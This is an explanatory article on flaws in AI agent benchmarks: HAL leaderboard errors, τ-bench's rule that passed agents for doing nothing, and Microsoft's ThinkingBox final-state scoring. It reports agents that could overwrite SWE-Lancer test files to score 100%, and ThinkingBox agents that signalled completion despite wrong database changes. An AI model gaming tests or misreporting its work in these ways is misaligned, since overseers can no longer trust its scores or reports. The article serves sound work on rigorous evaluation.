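HAL logs model calls with a tracing library. When one program passes a call on to another, the library can record it twice, as an outer entry and an inner entry with the same response. HAL counted both. Liu found the error by comparing the published usage with the total from the outermost entries alone. The published figure was exactly double that total in 70 of 134 runs and equal to it in 46. The leaderboard listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, although it had cost $74.99.

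HAL doubled the costs of some agents but not others, depending on the scaffold and the model's provider, which changed which agents looked like good value. This makes HAL's other cost comparisons less certain. Liu did not check Online Mind2Web, but if HAL doubled only one of Claude Sonnet 4's two costs there, the true gap between the scaffolds was about 3-fold or 13-fold, depending on which one, instead of 6.4-fold.

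The third error put the grader's actions into the agents' traces. The grader replays the reference actions in the agent's environment to work out what the database should contain. The environment adds every action to a single list, which HAL then saved as the agent's actions. Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline traces. In 58 of those traces, the agent had made no tool calls, but the trace contained the whole reference solution. An LLM judge that read such a trace would have good reason to pass the agent.

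Even Liu at first missed these actions in 73 episodes, because the original analysis covered only the end of each trace and the actions were in the middle. Liu published a correction in November.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors within five weeks of Liu's report. They added notes to the leaderboard warning that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and that the traces include reference actions. By 3 November 2026, they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived traces. Anyone who had already downloaded the data would have no warning of the errors in it.

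### New graders and old runs

The fourth error comes from a τ²-bench command that regrades saved runs under newer rules. In solo mode, the agent has no simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The command detects this mode by looking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a solo agent with a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. The command printed a warning for each failed call but no error, and produced scores 59 to 82 points lower than before.

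Liu confirmed the cause with a similar file whose agent had the expected name. That file got its original score again. By 3 November, τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied to Liu's report or adopted an outside contributor's proposed fix.

A correct change to a grader can also alter a ranking. After τ²-bench's maintainers fixed the grading of banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to joint fifth among 17 entries. The maintainers had warned users that old and new scores were not comparable, but they gave no such warning when they revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Those revisions changed the verdict on 77 of 800 saved runs, in both directions.

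Liu proposes a check for each of the four errors:

| Error | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded episodes | Publish the share of episodes that reached the grader beside each score |
| Doubled costs | Count only the outermost log entry for each call, and publish the ratio between the two totals |
| Grader's actions in the trace | Label every action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's |
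| Faulty re-grading | Name the grader's version, publish every changed verdict, and stop if too many replayed calls go wrong |

Liu also recommends storing a list of known errors inside each dataset, so that anyone who downloads the dataset gets the list too. These checks take little effort, and leaderboards should adopt them. But each one targets an error that someone has already found. To catch unfamiliar errors, a leaderboard could ask an outsider to recompute a sample of its scores from the raw logs, as Liu did.

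Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because they combine similar software. That is plausible, but a study of two leaderboards cannot show how common such errors are.

### Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing

Liu took the benchmarks' grading rules as given, but the rules can be wrong too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. A task is faulty if an agent can solve it without the ability the task is meant to test, or can't solve it despite having that ability. A grader is faulty if its verdict doesn't match whether the agent succeeded. Seven benchmarks had faulty tasks and seven had faulty graders.

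The best-known example comes from τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these tasks, the grader passed any run that left the database unchanged, so an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
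| KernelBench | The tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Scores for correct code were about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | An LLM judge accepted empty replies, and text matching ignored irrelevant extra text | Scores were 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld | Websites had changed, so the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed | One agent's score on browser tasks was 28 points too low |

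The OSWorld fault differs from the others because the grader rejected correct work. It affected 13 of the 46 browser tasks.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with separate parts for tasks, graders and reporting results. Benchmark designers should clear data left by earlier tasks, prevent agents from accessing the answers, and include an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. A grader that compares final states should accept every state a successful agent could produce and also check data the agent had no reason to change. Designers who use an LLM judge should measure its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people.

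The researchers used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause and measures the delay. The grader had passed any run in which the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never executed it. Fixing this and a second fault removed an overestimate of 33 points.

The other faults date from 2025, and current versions of those benchmarks may no longer have them. The do-nothing rule was still in the version of τ-bench that HAL used. Newer benchmarks also need repairs. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) reports that Microsoft found 22 flawed tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 and then worked to help improve both.

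### ThinkingBox

Microsoft also has a newer benchmark, ThinkingBox, that avoids some of these faults. Kundu (2026) announced its release on Hugging Face in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*. ThinkingBox relies mainly on final-state scoring. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent fails because it never records a hotel guest's request for a quiet room.

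The benchmark has 507 invented business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the records, and a simulated user gives missing details only when the agent asks for them. An attempt fails if any change to the database is wrong, missing or extra.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, also required each task's check to reject an agent that does nothing. In one task, a traveller wants to move from a suite to a cheaper room, which needs a manager's approval. The agent has to leave the booking unchanged, but other records must match the expected state, so an empty reply would fail.

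Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed across 12 models, with 20 attempts at each task. In 67% of those failures, which were invisible without final-state scoring, the agent had called a tool that changes data, received no explicit error in its last tool result, and ended with a message that signalled completion. Of all failures, 78% had a wrong value in a field, 43% included a change the agent should not have made, and 25% lacked a required change.

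The 67% is a share of the failed runs. A developer would rather know how many of the runs that looked finished had failed. The paper's counts set a lower limit. There were 53,697 failed runs that looked finished, and only 41,827 runs passed, so at least

53,697 / (53,697 + 41,827) ≈ 56%

of the runs that looked finished had failed. The share is probably lower for the best models, since the 12 models together passed only 34% of their runs. The three signals are also deliberately weak. A shop that compared each refund with the price in the order record would catch errors that they miss.

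Repeating each task 20 times showed large differences in consistency:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

GPT-5.4 succeeded more often on average than GPT-6 Astra, but there were far more tasks that Astra passed on every attempt. Astra would be the better choice for refunds that nobody reviews.

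The ThinkingBox paper seems to have used two methods to calculate pass^20 in the same column. It gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%, while Microsoft's post gives 25.2%, which is the 128 tasks the model passed in all 20 runs divided by the total of 507. The paper's figure is higher because it raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. For Claude Opus 5, however, the paper and the post both give 47.5%, which is 241 of 507 tasks. The model passed another 160 tasks at least once, so the paper's formula would almost certainly give a higher score.

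The paper also gives two conflicting results for Claude Opus 4.6 on car insurance. The main table gives a success rate of 8.3%, but a chart gives a failure rate of 85.3%, which implies a success rate of 14.7%. The chart's figure matches Microsoft's first post, so the chart probably still shows an earlier result. Naming the version behind every score, as Liu advises, would help here.

Scores may also depend on the software that runs the benchmark. Li, Ko and colleagues count connection and other system errors as failed runs, while the adapter in Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation reports infrastructure failures separately. An agent with frequent connection problems could therefore score lower under the paper's method than with the adapter.

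The simulated user makes mistakes too. Two LLM judges checked 19,390 of its follow-up messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported claims. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged messages, and each confirmed only about half. The true rate is probably lower than 6.3%, but an agent could still fail a task because the simulated user invented a detail.

Errors in a grader matter more when developers use it for training. Microsoft used ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail verdict as a reward to train Qwen3.8-27B on tasks separate from the benchmark. After training, the model passed 107 benchmark tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38. The same kind of training could reward an agent for overwriting the tests if it used a check like SWE-Lancer's.

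### Rules or a judge?

When a reference exists, rule-based grading is still usually more dependable than an LLM judge. A judge would not have prevented most of the errors on HAL, because it can also fail to run, its cost can also be logged twice, and it would have read the same contaminated traces. In Im's study, final-state scoring matched human labels much more often than the judge did.

Rule-based graders are also easier to audit. When Liu reran the grader at each recorded ending, it reproduced the reward for all 1,951 graded HAL episodes, which made it possible to separate the grader's verdicts from missing ones. If an LLM judge changed its verdict in such a test, the cause could be a software fault, a model update or chance.

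But a dependable rule limits what a benchmark can cover. Li, Ko and colleagues left out tasks with several defensible outcomes because each task can have only one correct final state. In 477 of the 507 tasks, they also ignore what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could make the right refund, tell the customer that the shop had refused it, and still pass. They accept this to keep differences between judges from affecting the main score.

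For the other 30 tasks, they add yes-or-no questions for a judge, such as whether the reply says a quiet room is subject to availability. Using a judge is sensible here because the reply can say this in many acceptable ways and no database field records whether it did.

Before relying on its own grader, the invented shop could run two simple agents through the same scaffold. The first would do nothing and should fail every task, including those where the right decision is to refuse a refund. If it passes any, the grader has a rule like τ-bench's that passes an agent for doing nothing. The second would follow the reference solution and should pass. If it fails, some episodes may not be reaching the grader. Neither agent would reveal a wrong refund amount in the reference solution, so someone would still have to check the solutions by hand.
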